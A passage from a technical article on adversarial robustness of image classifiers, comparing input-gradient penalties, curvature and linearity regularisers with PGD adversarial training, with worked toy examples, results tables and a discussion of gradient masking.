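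| Radius ε | Attacked image | s | True loss | True rise | First-order rise, 0.807ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.661 | 0.403 |

The formula underestimates the rise in the loss by a tenth at radius 0.1 and by almost two fifths at radius 0.5, because this loss curves upwards and its tangent line lies below it. In a deep network the loss can curve either way, so the formula can also overestimate the rise.

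The error in the first-order estimate can also hide a misclassification. The attacker changes the classifier's answer once ε exceeds 1/3, where the true loss is log 2, or 0.693. The estimate does not reach 0.693 until ε is 0.47, so between those radii the estimated loss would still indicate a correct answer. All the curvature in this example comes from the cross-entropy loss, because the scores are linear in the pixels, but a deep network adds its own curvature.

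Many early versions of adversarial training averaged the clean loss with the attacked loss instead of using the attacked loss alone. Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues covers this case. To first order,

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + v*) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*

where v* is the worst perturbation of radius ε. The clean half of the average contributes no penalty, so the weight drops from ε to ε/2. In the example, the average at radius 0.1 is 0.358 and the formula gives 0.354. At small radii, then, training on perturbed images and penalising the gradient are nearly the same method, and they can differ only as far as the loss departs from a straight line.

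### The penalty for a quadratic cost

Later researchers use a form of Drucker and Le Cun's penalty that squares the gradient norm. The square follows from the model of the attacker in Finlay and Oberman's *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), not from a fixed radius. They let the attacker use a perturbation v of any size and subtract ‖v‖²/(2δ) from the gain, where a larger constant δ reduces the amount subtracted. They argued that a fixed radius ties training to one scale, so an image may be safe within the radius and vulnerable just outside it.

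To first order, a perturbation of size r in the best direction gains r‖g‖_* and costs r²/(2δ). The difference is largest where its derivative, ‖g‖_* − r/δ, is zero. The attacker therefore chooses the size r = δ‖g‖_*, and substituting it gives the training objective

L(x) + (δ/2)‖g‖_*²

The size of the perturbation now depends on the image. The table compares the two penalties, with both ε and δ set to 0.1.

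| Dual norm of g | Unsquared penalty | Squared penalty | Implied perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A small reduction in the gradient norm lowers the unsquared penalty by ε times that reduction for every image. It lowers the squared penalty by δ‖g‖_* times the reduction, which is eight times as much for the last image as for the first. Training with the squared penalty therefore puts the most weight on the images with the largest gradients.

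Under cross-entropy, these tend to be images that the network gets wrong or only just gets right. In the two-pixel example, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is three times the probability of the wrong category, so it is 0.03 when the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and 2.7 when that probability is 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the penalty on the confident image is equivalent to assuming that the attacker can move its pixels by only 0.003. That may be reasonable, because a confident answer is harder to overturn, but standard tests measure protection out to the same radius for every image, which is a different goal.

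The squared penalty has one theoretical advantage, which is that Finlay and Oberman could turn the approximation into an upper bound. Suppose that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and that its curvature nowhere exceeds C, measured along perturbations of norm 1. A perturbation of size r then raises the loss by at most r‖g‖_* + Cr²/2. Subtracting the cost leaves

r‖g‖_* − r²(1 − δC)/(2δ)

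If δ is below 1/C, the r² term is negative and the expression has a maximum. Proposition 3.1 of the paper states the result: the value of the quadratic-cost training problem is at most the average of

L(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖_*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

If δ is 1/C or more, the attacker's possible gain from curvature keeps pace with the cost or outgrows it, and the argument gives no finite bound. (The paper prints the curvature term as Cr² without the half, but the stated λ requires the half.)

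In the two-pixel example C is 2.25, so δ must be below 0.444. With δ = 0.2, the first-order formula gives 0.378 for the attacker's best net result, which is below the true value of 0.420. The bound allows for curvature and, with λ = 0.364, gives 0.432. This slight overestimate is safer for a defence than an underestimate.

Finlay and Oberman point out that a user need not know δ or C, because the single setting λ combines them. However, solving the formula for δ gives δ = λ/(1 + λC), which stays below 1/C however large λ becomes. A stronger penalty can therefore extend the guarantee only up to that limit, unless training also reduces the curvature. C is a maximum over all inputs, which nobody can compute for a large network, and it changes with the weights. The proposition does not cover networks with ReLU activations, because their kinks violate the smoothness condition, although Finlay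 and Oberman used ReLU in their main experiments.

### How training computes the penalty

The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, and training has to differentiate the penalty again with respect to the weights. With double backpropagation, one update runs as follows.

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, which gives the input gradient g.
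3. Compute the penalty from g, for example (δ/2)‖g‖₂².
4. Backpropagate from the penalty to the weights, through the calculations of both earlier passes.
5. Add the derivatives of the ordinary loss and adjust the weights.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the fourth step as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, whose first half is the forward pass and whose second half is the backward pass. Every weight is used in both halves, first to compute the scores and then to compute the gradient, so its derivative is the sum of two contributions.

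A network can reduce the penalty either by becoming less sensitive to the pixels or by becoming more confident, and more confidence alone does not make it more robust. The two-pixel classifier is small enough to calculate both effects by hand. The ℓ1 norm of its gradient is q(|w₁| + |w₂|), where q = 0.269 is the probability of the wrong category. Raising w₁ increases |w₁| + |w₂|, which contributes +0.269 to the derivative of the norm. It also raises the score gap s and so lowers q, which contributes −0.354. The total is −0.085, so the penalty pushes w₁ up from 2. For w₂ the two contributions have the same sign, and the penalty pushes it from −1 towards zero.

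In a network with ReLU activations, the scores are piecewise linear, so their gradient with respect to the image is constant within each piece. Etmann shows that the penalty still varies with the weights, so training can use it to adjust them. The penalty jumps when a change in the weights moves an image from one piece to another, but averaging over a batch of images smooths out much of this.

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks, so they used finite differences instead, estimating the slope of the loss from its values at two nearby points.

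1. Compute g at the clean image by ordinary backpropagation.
2. Divide g by its length to get a direction d of ℓ2 norm 1, or set d to zero if g is zero.
3. Detach d, which means treating it as a constant from here on.
4. Take a short step of length h to the image x + hd.
5. Use ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)² as the estimate of ‖g‖₂².
6. Backpropagate from this estimate, together with the ordinary loss, to the weights.

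Detaching the direction d removes the second derivative. Although d depends on the weights, treating it as constant introduces no first-order error. The loss already rises fastest along d, so turning d slightly does not change the slope to first order. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation constant in PGD training for the same reason.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the direction is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The estimate then approaches ‖g‖₁²/N, so a given λ produces a much weaker penalty than it would with ‖g‖₁². The published algorithm also multiplies the penalty by λ where the derivation has λ/2. Neither difference matters if the experimenter tunes λ, but because of both, values of λ can't be compared directly between papers.

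The method measures the slope over a step of length h from the image. Finlay and Oberman set h to 0.01 in ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ test that lets every value of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8/255 covers a region whose corners are 1.74 from the image, so the step is less than a hundredth of that distance.

With a longer step, the curvature of the loss affects the estimate more. In the two-pixel example the exact value of ‖g‖₂² is 0.362, while the estimate is 0.368 with h = 0.01 and 0.425 with h = 0.1. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful, because minimising the estimate also penalises upward curvature of the loss near the image. Double backpropagation doesn't have this effect, because it uses only the gradient at the clean image. At a step of 0.01, though, the contribution from curvature is likely to be small unless the loss bends very sharply.

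The finite-difference method of Ororbia and colleagues makes the relation to adversarial training especially clear. For an unsquared ℓ1 penalty of weight λ and a signed step of size φ, it changes the weights using

(1 − λ/φ) × (weight gradient at the clean image) + (λ/φ) × (weight gradient at the perturbed image)

If λ equals φ, the clean term disappears and the method becomes training on fast gradient sign images of radius φ. If λ is half of φ, it becomes the equal average of clean and attacked losses in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' proposition. If λ is larger than φ, the clean loss gets a negative coefficient. With φ = 0.01 and λ = 0.03, the coefficients are −2 for the clean loss and 3 for the attacked loss. Training then measures how the loss changes over a distance of 0.01 and extrapolates linearly to 0.03. One-step adversarial training measures the loss at the full radius. PGD training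 does too, but recomputes its direction at each step.

### Penalising the loss or every score

Papers use "gradient penalty" for two kinds of penalty that behave differently. The penalties derived above act on the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per pixel value. Others act on the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel value. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The usual measure of its size is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries.

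By the chain rule, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. Each row's weight is the predicted probability of its class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class.

When the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.99, the weight of that category is −0.01, and the other weights add up to 0.01. Multiplying the rows by such small weights makes the loss gradient tiny even when the scores are very sensitive to the pixels.

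In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) raised this point against penalising the loss gradient, and instead penalised the unsquared ℓ1 norm of the whole Jacobian. That penalty stays active on images the network already classifies with confidence. It can also needlessly discourage changes that raise all the scores equally, which cannot alter the predicted class.

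Seck and colleagues had modest results on MNIST. Under a one-step attack of radius 0.3, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 50 increased the accuracy of three networks from 22.64 to 45.09 percent, from 3.17 to 6.35 and from 13.66 to 29.92, with almost no change in clean accuracy. They acknowledged that this was not enough to call the networks robust. Adding a less computationally demanding version of the penalty to one-step adversarial training helped in some settings. In one network, a weight of 50 raised accuracy under attack from 95.52 to 97.25 percent, but a weight of 1,000 lowered it to 94.65.

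A full Jacobian penalty also takes more computation, since each score needs its own backward pass. Etmann counts the main operations for a network of L layers and K categories. Double backpropagation on the loss gradient takes 4L − 1 operations, including the ordinary training step, while a straightforward Jacobian penalty takes 2L − 1 + K(3L − 1). With 20 layers and 10 categories, the counts are 79 and 629. Etmann found a way to save up to a third of the work when the activation functions are piecewise linear, as with ReLU, but the computation still grows with the number of categories, which makes the full penalty unattractive for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

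### The argument for a penalty

Advocates of the penalty point out that PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation and needs several passes through the network to produce each training image. The penalty replaces those passes with a formula. Finlay and Oberman reported robustness competitive with PGD training in a fraction of the time, though they acknowledged that earlier gradient penalties had not been competitive.

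Another advantage of the penalty is that, with double backpropagation, the network trains only on natural images, so its training does not depend on the step size, number of steps or starting point of a particular attack. The finite-difference version does evaluate the loss at a shifted image, but the shift is far too small to see.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that a network with a large input gradient is vulnerable to small steps along it, however the loss behaves further from the input. On this view, any successful defence has to reduce the gradients somehow, and a penalty does so directly.

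The most formal part of the case is a pair of robustness bounds from Finlay and Oberman. Let ℓ₀ be a value of the loss below which the network is always right. For cross-entropy, log 2 will do. If the dual norm of the gradient never exceeds M at any input, then changing the answer takes a perturbation of size at least

(ℓ₀ − L(x))/M

This follows because the loss has to climb from L(x) to ℓ₀ and can rise no faster than M. The bound is often very loose, since M describes the steepest point anywhere. A tighter version uses the gradient at the image itself and a quantity ω(ε), the largest error that the first-order approximation makes for any perturbation up to size ε. No perturbation smaller than ε can change the answer if

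(ℓ₀ − L(x) − ω(ε))/‖g‖_* ≥ ε

In the two-pixel example, the attacker needs a radius of 0.333. The gradient norm never exceeds 3, so the simpler bound guarantees a radius of only 0.380/3, or 0.127. The curvature limit of 2.25 means that ω(ε) is at most 1.125ε², and with that value the tighter bound guarantees 0.324, close to the true radius.

By the inequality, a network is robust at an image when the loss, the gradient and the approximation error are all small. Ordinary training lowers the loss and the penalty shrinks the gradient. An exact gradient penalty does not control the approximation error, which is why Finlay and Oberman emphasise the side effect of finite differences. They measured a much smaller approximation error in their penalised networks than in undefended ones, and a similarly small error in PGD-trained networks.

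For deep networks, nobody can compute M or ω(ε) exactly. Finlay and Oberman estimated both by sampling images and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values, and the resulting bound failed on some test images. Their figures are therefore estimates of robustness, and an attack could still succeed with a perturbation smaller than the estimated limit.

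## How far the first-order approximation holds

The accuracy of the first-order approximation depends partly on the training method, because training strongly affects how close to linear the loss is within the allowed region.

### When curvature overtakes the gradient

A closer approximation adds a second-order term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for pixel value i changes as pixel value j increases. In any one direction, the expansion reduces to two numbers, the slope s and the curvature κ. Moving a distance r in that direction raises the loss by about

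rs + ½κr²

The curvature term exceeds the gradient term when the distance r is greater than 2s/κ, where s is the slope and κ is the curvature. For s = 1 and κ = 8, this threshold is r = 0.25. At r = 0.025, the gradient term accounts for 10/11 of the rise in loss.

A gradient penalty lowers the slope s. If the curvature κ stays the same, the crossover moves closer to the image. For example, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 moves the crossover from 0.25 to about 0.06. The penalty therefore makes the first-order formula a less accurate guide to the remaining vulnerability, unless training also lowers the curvature.

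Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out what this means for robustness. Let c be the loss gap, the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes (log 2 minus the clean loss, for two categories). Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction u where the loss bends upwards most. If the quadratic expansion is exact, the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is at least

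(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and at most the same expression with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. The table gives the resulting distance for a loss gap of 0.5.

| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0.5 | Gradient norm near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | unlimited |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

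Without curvature, halving the gradient doubles the safe distance. At a curvature of 24, halving the gradient increases the distance by about a tenth, and reducing the gradient to zero increases it by only about a fifth. The distance cannot exceed √(2c/ν), however small the gradient becomes.

The gradient tends to point in the direction of high curvature. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.43 between the gradient g and the high-curvature direction u in an ordinary ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network), and 0.90 after a few epochs of further training on adversarial images. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02.

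The same further training sharply reduced the curvature, so an attacker gained much less from extra steps. At a radius of 4/255, the ordinary network classified 38.0 percent of images correctly after a single signed gradient step and 0.2 percent after 20 steps of PGD. The retrained network classified 61.0 and 56.9 percent correctly. At this radius, a linear approximation is very poor for the ordinary network and fairly good for the retrained one.

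### Three conditions for robustness

The quadratic expansion is also an approximation. Proposition 2.2 of Finlay and Oberman gives a tighter robustness bound without it, using the linearisation error ω(ε), which is the most the loss rises above its linear approximation within distance ε of any image. An image is safe out to distance ε if its loss gap is at least ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε). A large gap, a small gradient and a small linearisation error are therefore enough for robustness.

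A small gradient doesn't make a classifier more robust if the gap between the class probabilities shrinks with it. Finlay and Oberman give the example of a form of defensive distillation that raises the temperature of the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The higher temperature flattens the gradients, but it also narrows the gap by pushing all the probabilities towards equality.

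Finlay and Oberman measured the linearisation error on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with either PGD or their finite-difference version of the squared ℓ2 penalty. Their loss was the highest probability given to a wrong category minus the probability given to the correct one, which is zero where the predicted category changes. Distances are in ℓ2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean gradient norm | ω(0.5) | ω(1.0) |
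|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.13 |
| PGD, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.0% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 79.7% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For the strongly penalised network, an image with an average gradient is safe against perturbations of size up to 0.5 if the correct category leads in probability by 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.02, or about 0.2. The ordinary network would need a lead of 3.3, which is impossible because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

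This is the best evidence that a gradient penalty can also make the loss more linear in a convolutional network. At the strongest settings, the penalised and PGD-trained networks are about equally linear. But the penalised network has four points less clean accuracy, and a distance of 1.0 is well short of the 1.74 from a CIFAR-10 image to the corners of the 8/255 region. The results look less favourable to the penalty at weaker settings. If curvature were constant, doubling the distance would quadruple the error. The error does quadruple for the network trained with PGD at 2/255, but it grows about sixfold for the penalty with λ = 0.1, which suggests that the curvature increases away from the image. The evidence for this is weak, because it is a single ratio of estimates fitted to sampled extremes.

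### PGD as a power iteration

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) argued in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that the input gradient can miss the worst direction even without curvature in the network, when the scores are exactly linear in the pixels.

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, a perturbation δ changes the scores by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the scores. The operator norm of J is the largest change in the scores that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause. When the ℓ2 norm measures both perturbations and scores, it equals the largest singular value of J, and the standard way to find it is power iteration:

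1. Start with any direction v in pixel space.
2. Multiply by J to find how the scores move.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose Jᵀ to get back to pixel space.
4. Rescale to norm 1 and repeat from line 2.

Each round amplifies the part of v to which the scores are most sensitive, until v consists almost entirely of that part. A PGD step has the same structure, since its forward pass computes the scores and its backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ.

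Theorem 1 of the paper makes the correspondence exact under three conditions. The attack must maximise the distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ between the perturbed and clean scores, the whole allowed region must lie within one linear piece, and the step size must be so large that each projected step forgets the previous one. Adversarial training that adds λ times this distance to the clean loss then minimises

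L(x) + λε‖J‖

with the operator norm that matches the attacker's limit. In that setting, adversarial training is itself a penalty on sensitivity. The difference from a gradient penalty is in which sensitivity it measures.

The input gradient is Jᵀ multiplied by a single direction in score space, which the cross-entropy loss sets from the current probabilities. Roth and colleagues therefore compare it to one round of a power iteration that usually needs several. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and the correct category has probability 0.900, category A has 0.095 and category B has 0.005. A's score rises by 10 per unit of the first pixel, B's rises by 100 per unit of the second, and the correct score stays fixed. The input gradient is (0.95, 0.50), so it points mainly towards A, and more than three quarters of a squared ℓ2 penalty would come from A. Yet B takes a smaller change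 to reach, since raising the second pixel by 0.052 makes B the predicted category, whereas A needs a rise of 0.225 in the first.

| Perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.055 | Rise in A's score (2.2 needed) | Rise in B's score (5.2 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Along the input gradient | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| After one more round of power iteration | 0.01 | 5.5 |

PGD with cross-entropy also finds this error within a few steps, because each step makes B more probable and so turns the next gradient towards the second pixel.

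The second-order expansion explains the miss. The scores here have no curvature, but the cross-entropy loss does. Along the second pixel, the loss has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 100² × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 50, so the second-order term exceeds the first-order term beyond a distance of about 0.02, well inside the radius.

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues compared PGD training with a direct penalty on the operator norm at each image, choosing the penalty's strength so that clean accuracy roughly matched. Clean accuracy on a seven-layer convolutional network was 83.6 percent with ℓ2 PGD training and 84.6 percent with the penalty; on a much larger network, it was 91.8 and 91.3 percent. On both networks, the two methods had nearly the same robust accuracy under a ten-step attack at every radius plotted. Penalizing the weight matrices instead, which takes less compute but ignores the images,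 hardly improved robustness.

These results support the equivalence and suggest that it holds well beyond a single linear piece. Roth and colleagues found the linear approximation accurate out to about the training radius for both methods. They also write that their results explain why input-gradient penalties fail against iterative attacks, but they trained no network with such a penalty. They found that successful perturbations align with the dominant singular vectors of J, which does not show that a penalised network stays sensitive along those vectors. Training averages the penalty over many images, and B will have a higher probability on some of them than on this one.

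### Measurements along the attack path

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made the missing comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, although on a transformer. Their network, a Swin transformer, divides the image into patches and relates them to one another using attention in place of most of the convolutions. It also uses smooth activation functions, which matter a lot for the penalty. They trained one copy on ImageNet with an unsquared ℓ1 gradient penalty and another with three-step PGD at a radius of 4/255. Clean accuracy was 77.8 percent with the penalty and 77.2 percent with PGD.

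| Average over images | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature | about 10⁶ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Curvature divided by gradient norm | about 10⁴ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Linearity error | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first three rows describe the loss at the clean image, and the two robust networks are almost indistinguishable on these measures. Although the gradient penalty contains no curvature term, it lowered the curvature in this network by about six orders of magnitude, at least at the points where training applied the penalty.

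The last row covers the region around the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues drew two random perturbations within the radius, chose a random point on the line between them, and squared the difference between the loss at that point and a linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. The penalised network's average error is 2.3 times that of the PGD-trained one. A few extreme images inflate both averages, and on a logarithmic scale the typical ratio is nearer 1.7. Both networks' errors are far smaller than the ordinary network's.

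Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on 1,000 images and recorded the loss, gradient and curvature at points between each clean image and its attacked version. The penalised network had the lower loss very close to the clean image, but the PGD-trained network had the lower loss further out. The penalised network's gradient grew faster than the PGD-trained network's, and its curvature relative to the gradient rose sharply a short way from the clean image. The loss and gradient of the PGD-trained network also increased considerably along the path, so the loss was not flat for either network.

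The figures at the clean image could not have ruled this out. With a curvature-to-gradient ratio of 2.15, the second-order term overtakes the first-order term at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.9 in the direction of greatest curvature, if the gradient also points that way. The corners of the 4/255 region are about 6 away, because an ImageNet image at this resolution has about 150,000 values. The comparison is pessimistic, because an attack spreads its change over many directions with much less curvature, but it still shows that a measurement at the centre is reliable for only a small part of the region.

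Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean images, matching PGD training at exactly the points it trained on. That fits the pattern well and would help explain why the PGD-trained network was about five points more robust at 4/255, and why the gap was smaller at smaller radii.

### Penalising the departure from a straight line

If the weakness of a gradient penalty is curvature that it does not control, the obvious remedy is to penalise the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with a method they called CURE, for curvature regularisation. Computing the full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image would mean more than nine million entries, so they compared gradients at two nearby points. For a direction z and a step h, the product Hz is approximately

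(∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

and the penalty is the squared length of this vector. Averaging over random directions would penalise all curvature equally. Since only a few eigenvalues of H are large, CURE instead concentrates on directions where the curvature is likely to be high, such as that of the gradient. The step h also sets the scale of the measurement. In a ReLU network the scores have zero curvature at almost every point, and only a comparison over some distance detects how the slope changes from one linear piece to the next.

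At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD, CURE reached 36.3 percent robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 41.4 percent with a wider network. Ordinary training left both at zero. Since the penalty acts only on curvature, this is good evidence that low curvature helps cause robustness and is not just a side effect of adversarial training. Adversarial training reached 43.7 and 45.8 percent in the paper's table, matching the figures Mądry and colleagues published, so the paper is generous in calling CURE's results comparable.

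Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the linearisation error directly. For each image they define

γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |

which is the largest gap between the loss and its tangent anywhere in the allowed region. Unlike Finlay and Oberman's ω, it belongs to one image and counts errors in both directions.

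They first used γ to study PGD training itself, on a wide convolutional network at a radius of 8/255. γ was on the order of 10 when the training attack took one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 when it took four or more. A loss of 0.69 can already mean a wrong answer, so an error of 10 makes the first-order formula meaningless, while an error of 0.1 is tolerable for most images. An accurate formula would make a search for adversarial examples unnecessary, but the formula became accurate in networks whose training had already included a search of four or more steps.

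Their own method, local linearity regularisation, minimises

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ*|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the tangent is most wrong, and λ and μ are strength settings. The last term is a gradient penalty in one direction. It follows from their Proposition 4.1, which says that no perturbation can change the loss by more than |g·δ| + γ. Finding δ* takes an inner search, so the method gives up the main attraction of a gradient penalty, but Qin and colleagues found that the search needs far fewer steps than in PGD training.

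They also report that γ can be enough by itself, without the gradient term. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the loss can fall by at most L(x). If the loss is nearly linear around the image, a steep rise in one direction implies an equally steep fall in the opposite direction, which limits how steep the rise can be. Hence ε‖g‖_* is at most L(x) + γ, and the worst loss in the region is at most 2(L(x) + γ). With a clean loss of 0.2 and γ of 0.1, the worst loss is at most 0.6, which is too low for a misclassification. A low clean loss and a small γ therefore keep the gradient small, but the loss can have a small gradient at the image without being nearly linear around it. Adding the gradient term still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

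Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods for the CIFAR-10 comparison on the same wide network with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The strongest attack targeted each class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak attack, 8/255 | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
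| Local linearity | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack, but its accuracy drops eight points under the strongest one. Accuracy with the local linearity penalty drops only three points and ends up 2.3 points above that of PGD training, with higher clean accuracy as well. The smaller drop is expected if linearity makes a network's weaknesses easy to find. However, early stopping can improve PGD training by more than 2.3 points, so the table does not prove that a linearity penalty beats well-tuned PGD training. On ImageNet, the linearity method reached 47 percent accuracy at 4/255, measured on the first 1,000 test images.

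### Recent work on linearity

Researchers now use linearity penalties mostly to repair one-step adversarial training. You and Lee tested one such method from 2024, ELLE-A, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. It reached 43.52 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.14 percent on clean images. Ten-step PGD training reached 48.33 and 81.53 percent, so one-step training with the linearity penalty was still almost five points less accurate under attack.

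You and Lee's own loss handles the two sources of curvature separately. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores never exceeds ½, whatever the network. If a perturbation changes the scores by Δ, the attacked loss is therefore at most

L(x) + Δ·∇_f L + ¼‖Δ‖²

where ∇_f L is the gradient with respect to the scores. The bound covers the curvature that the two-pixel example exposed. The curvature of the network itself enters through Δ, which training measures on an actual perturbed image. Using this bound in place of the usual loss raised ELLE-A to 45.51 percent under AutoAttack and ten-step PGD training to 49.91, at a cost of 4.5 and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Across the methods they tested, it also generally lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images.

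In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss surface as one-step training broke down. Early on, the loss was roughly linear, and one-step and multi-step attacks did similar damage. A few weight updates before robustness collapsed, the surface around the images became strongly curved. In one network trained at a fixed radius of 8/255, accuracy under a one-step attack stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to give a low loss at the training radius, but the loss rose and fell again between the image and that radius.

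One method uses the second-order expansion to set the step size. It compares the gradients before and after each step, which training computes anyway, and shortens the next step when they differ. On CIFAR-10 the method almost always used the longest step allowed, which suggests that the loss stayed close to linear throughout training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step, and removing the adjustment reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56 to 17.23 percent.

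## Whether small gradients mean real robustness

PGD finds harmful perturbations by following the input gradient, and a gradient penalty trains the network to make that gradient small. If a penalised network withstands PGD, it may have few harmful perturbations left, or it may have many that PGD can no longer find by following the gradient. The second case is called gradient masking, a term Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017 for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that several earlier defences based on small gradients turned out to rely on gradient masking, and that researchers have been sceptical of such methods ever since.

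### Two ways to hide a vulnerability

The loss can be flat at an image and still rise nearby. Suppose an image has one pixel, with its original value at x = 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.1 either way. The loss is max(0, 10(x − 0.05)), which stays at zero until x = 0.05 and then climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.1. The gradient at the original image is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. A random start between −0.1 and 0.1 has a one in four chance of landing on the slope, where following the gradient increases the loss. Ten random starts would all miss the slope about 6 percent of the time.

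A gradient penalty would miss this slope too. The exact penalty at x = 0 is zero, and so is Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference estimate, which takes no step when the gradient is zero.

ReLU networks have many points where the gradient changes abruptly. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked a small, ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a single signed step of 8/255. The step switched 7.7 percent of the ReLU units on or off and changed which input 20.6 percent of the max-pooling units passed on. The gradient at the original image therefore described a somewhat different function from the one that classified the attacked image.

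An extremely confident classifier can also have small gradients without being robust. Suppose a two-category classifier takes one pixel x, its score gap is s = k(x − 0.45), and the image is at x = 0.5. For any positive k, the answer changes when the pixel falls below 0.45. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −k times the probability of the wrong category, and that probability shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the gradient approaches zero.

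| k | Score gap | Probability of wrong category | Loss gradient | Change needed to flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.27 | −5.4 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.000045 | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −7 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.05 |

A signed attack still works at k = 200, because it uses only the direction of the gradient. At k = 2,000, the gradient will usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the attack stops. AutoAttack's second loss function is meant to avoid this failure.

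A penalty on the loss gradient could encourage this kind of masking. Raising k from 20 to 200 makes the gradient almost 600 times smaller without moving the boundary.

Networks can become this confident without any defence. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's ordinary networks, the images that survived a one-step attack had an average loss of 0.0011 and an average gradient norm of 0.034, compared with 0.064 and 2.07 for the images that did not. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the same problem in convolutional networks that tell marked from empty bubbles on ballot papers. Numerical instability made the computed gradients zero, and standard attacks left some accuracy even with no limit on the perturbation. The attacks worked once they used a loss based on differences between scores. Lee and Chandrakasan had reported gradient masking in ordinary networks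 five years earlier, though Mahmood and colleagues knew of no previous case outside deliberate defences.

### Warning signs and their limits

Much of the present caution comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, incorrect, random or numerically unusable. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

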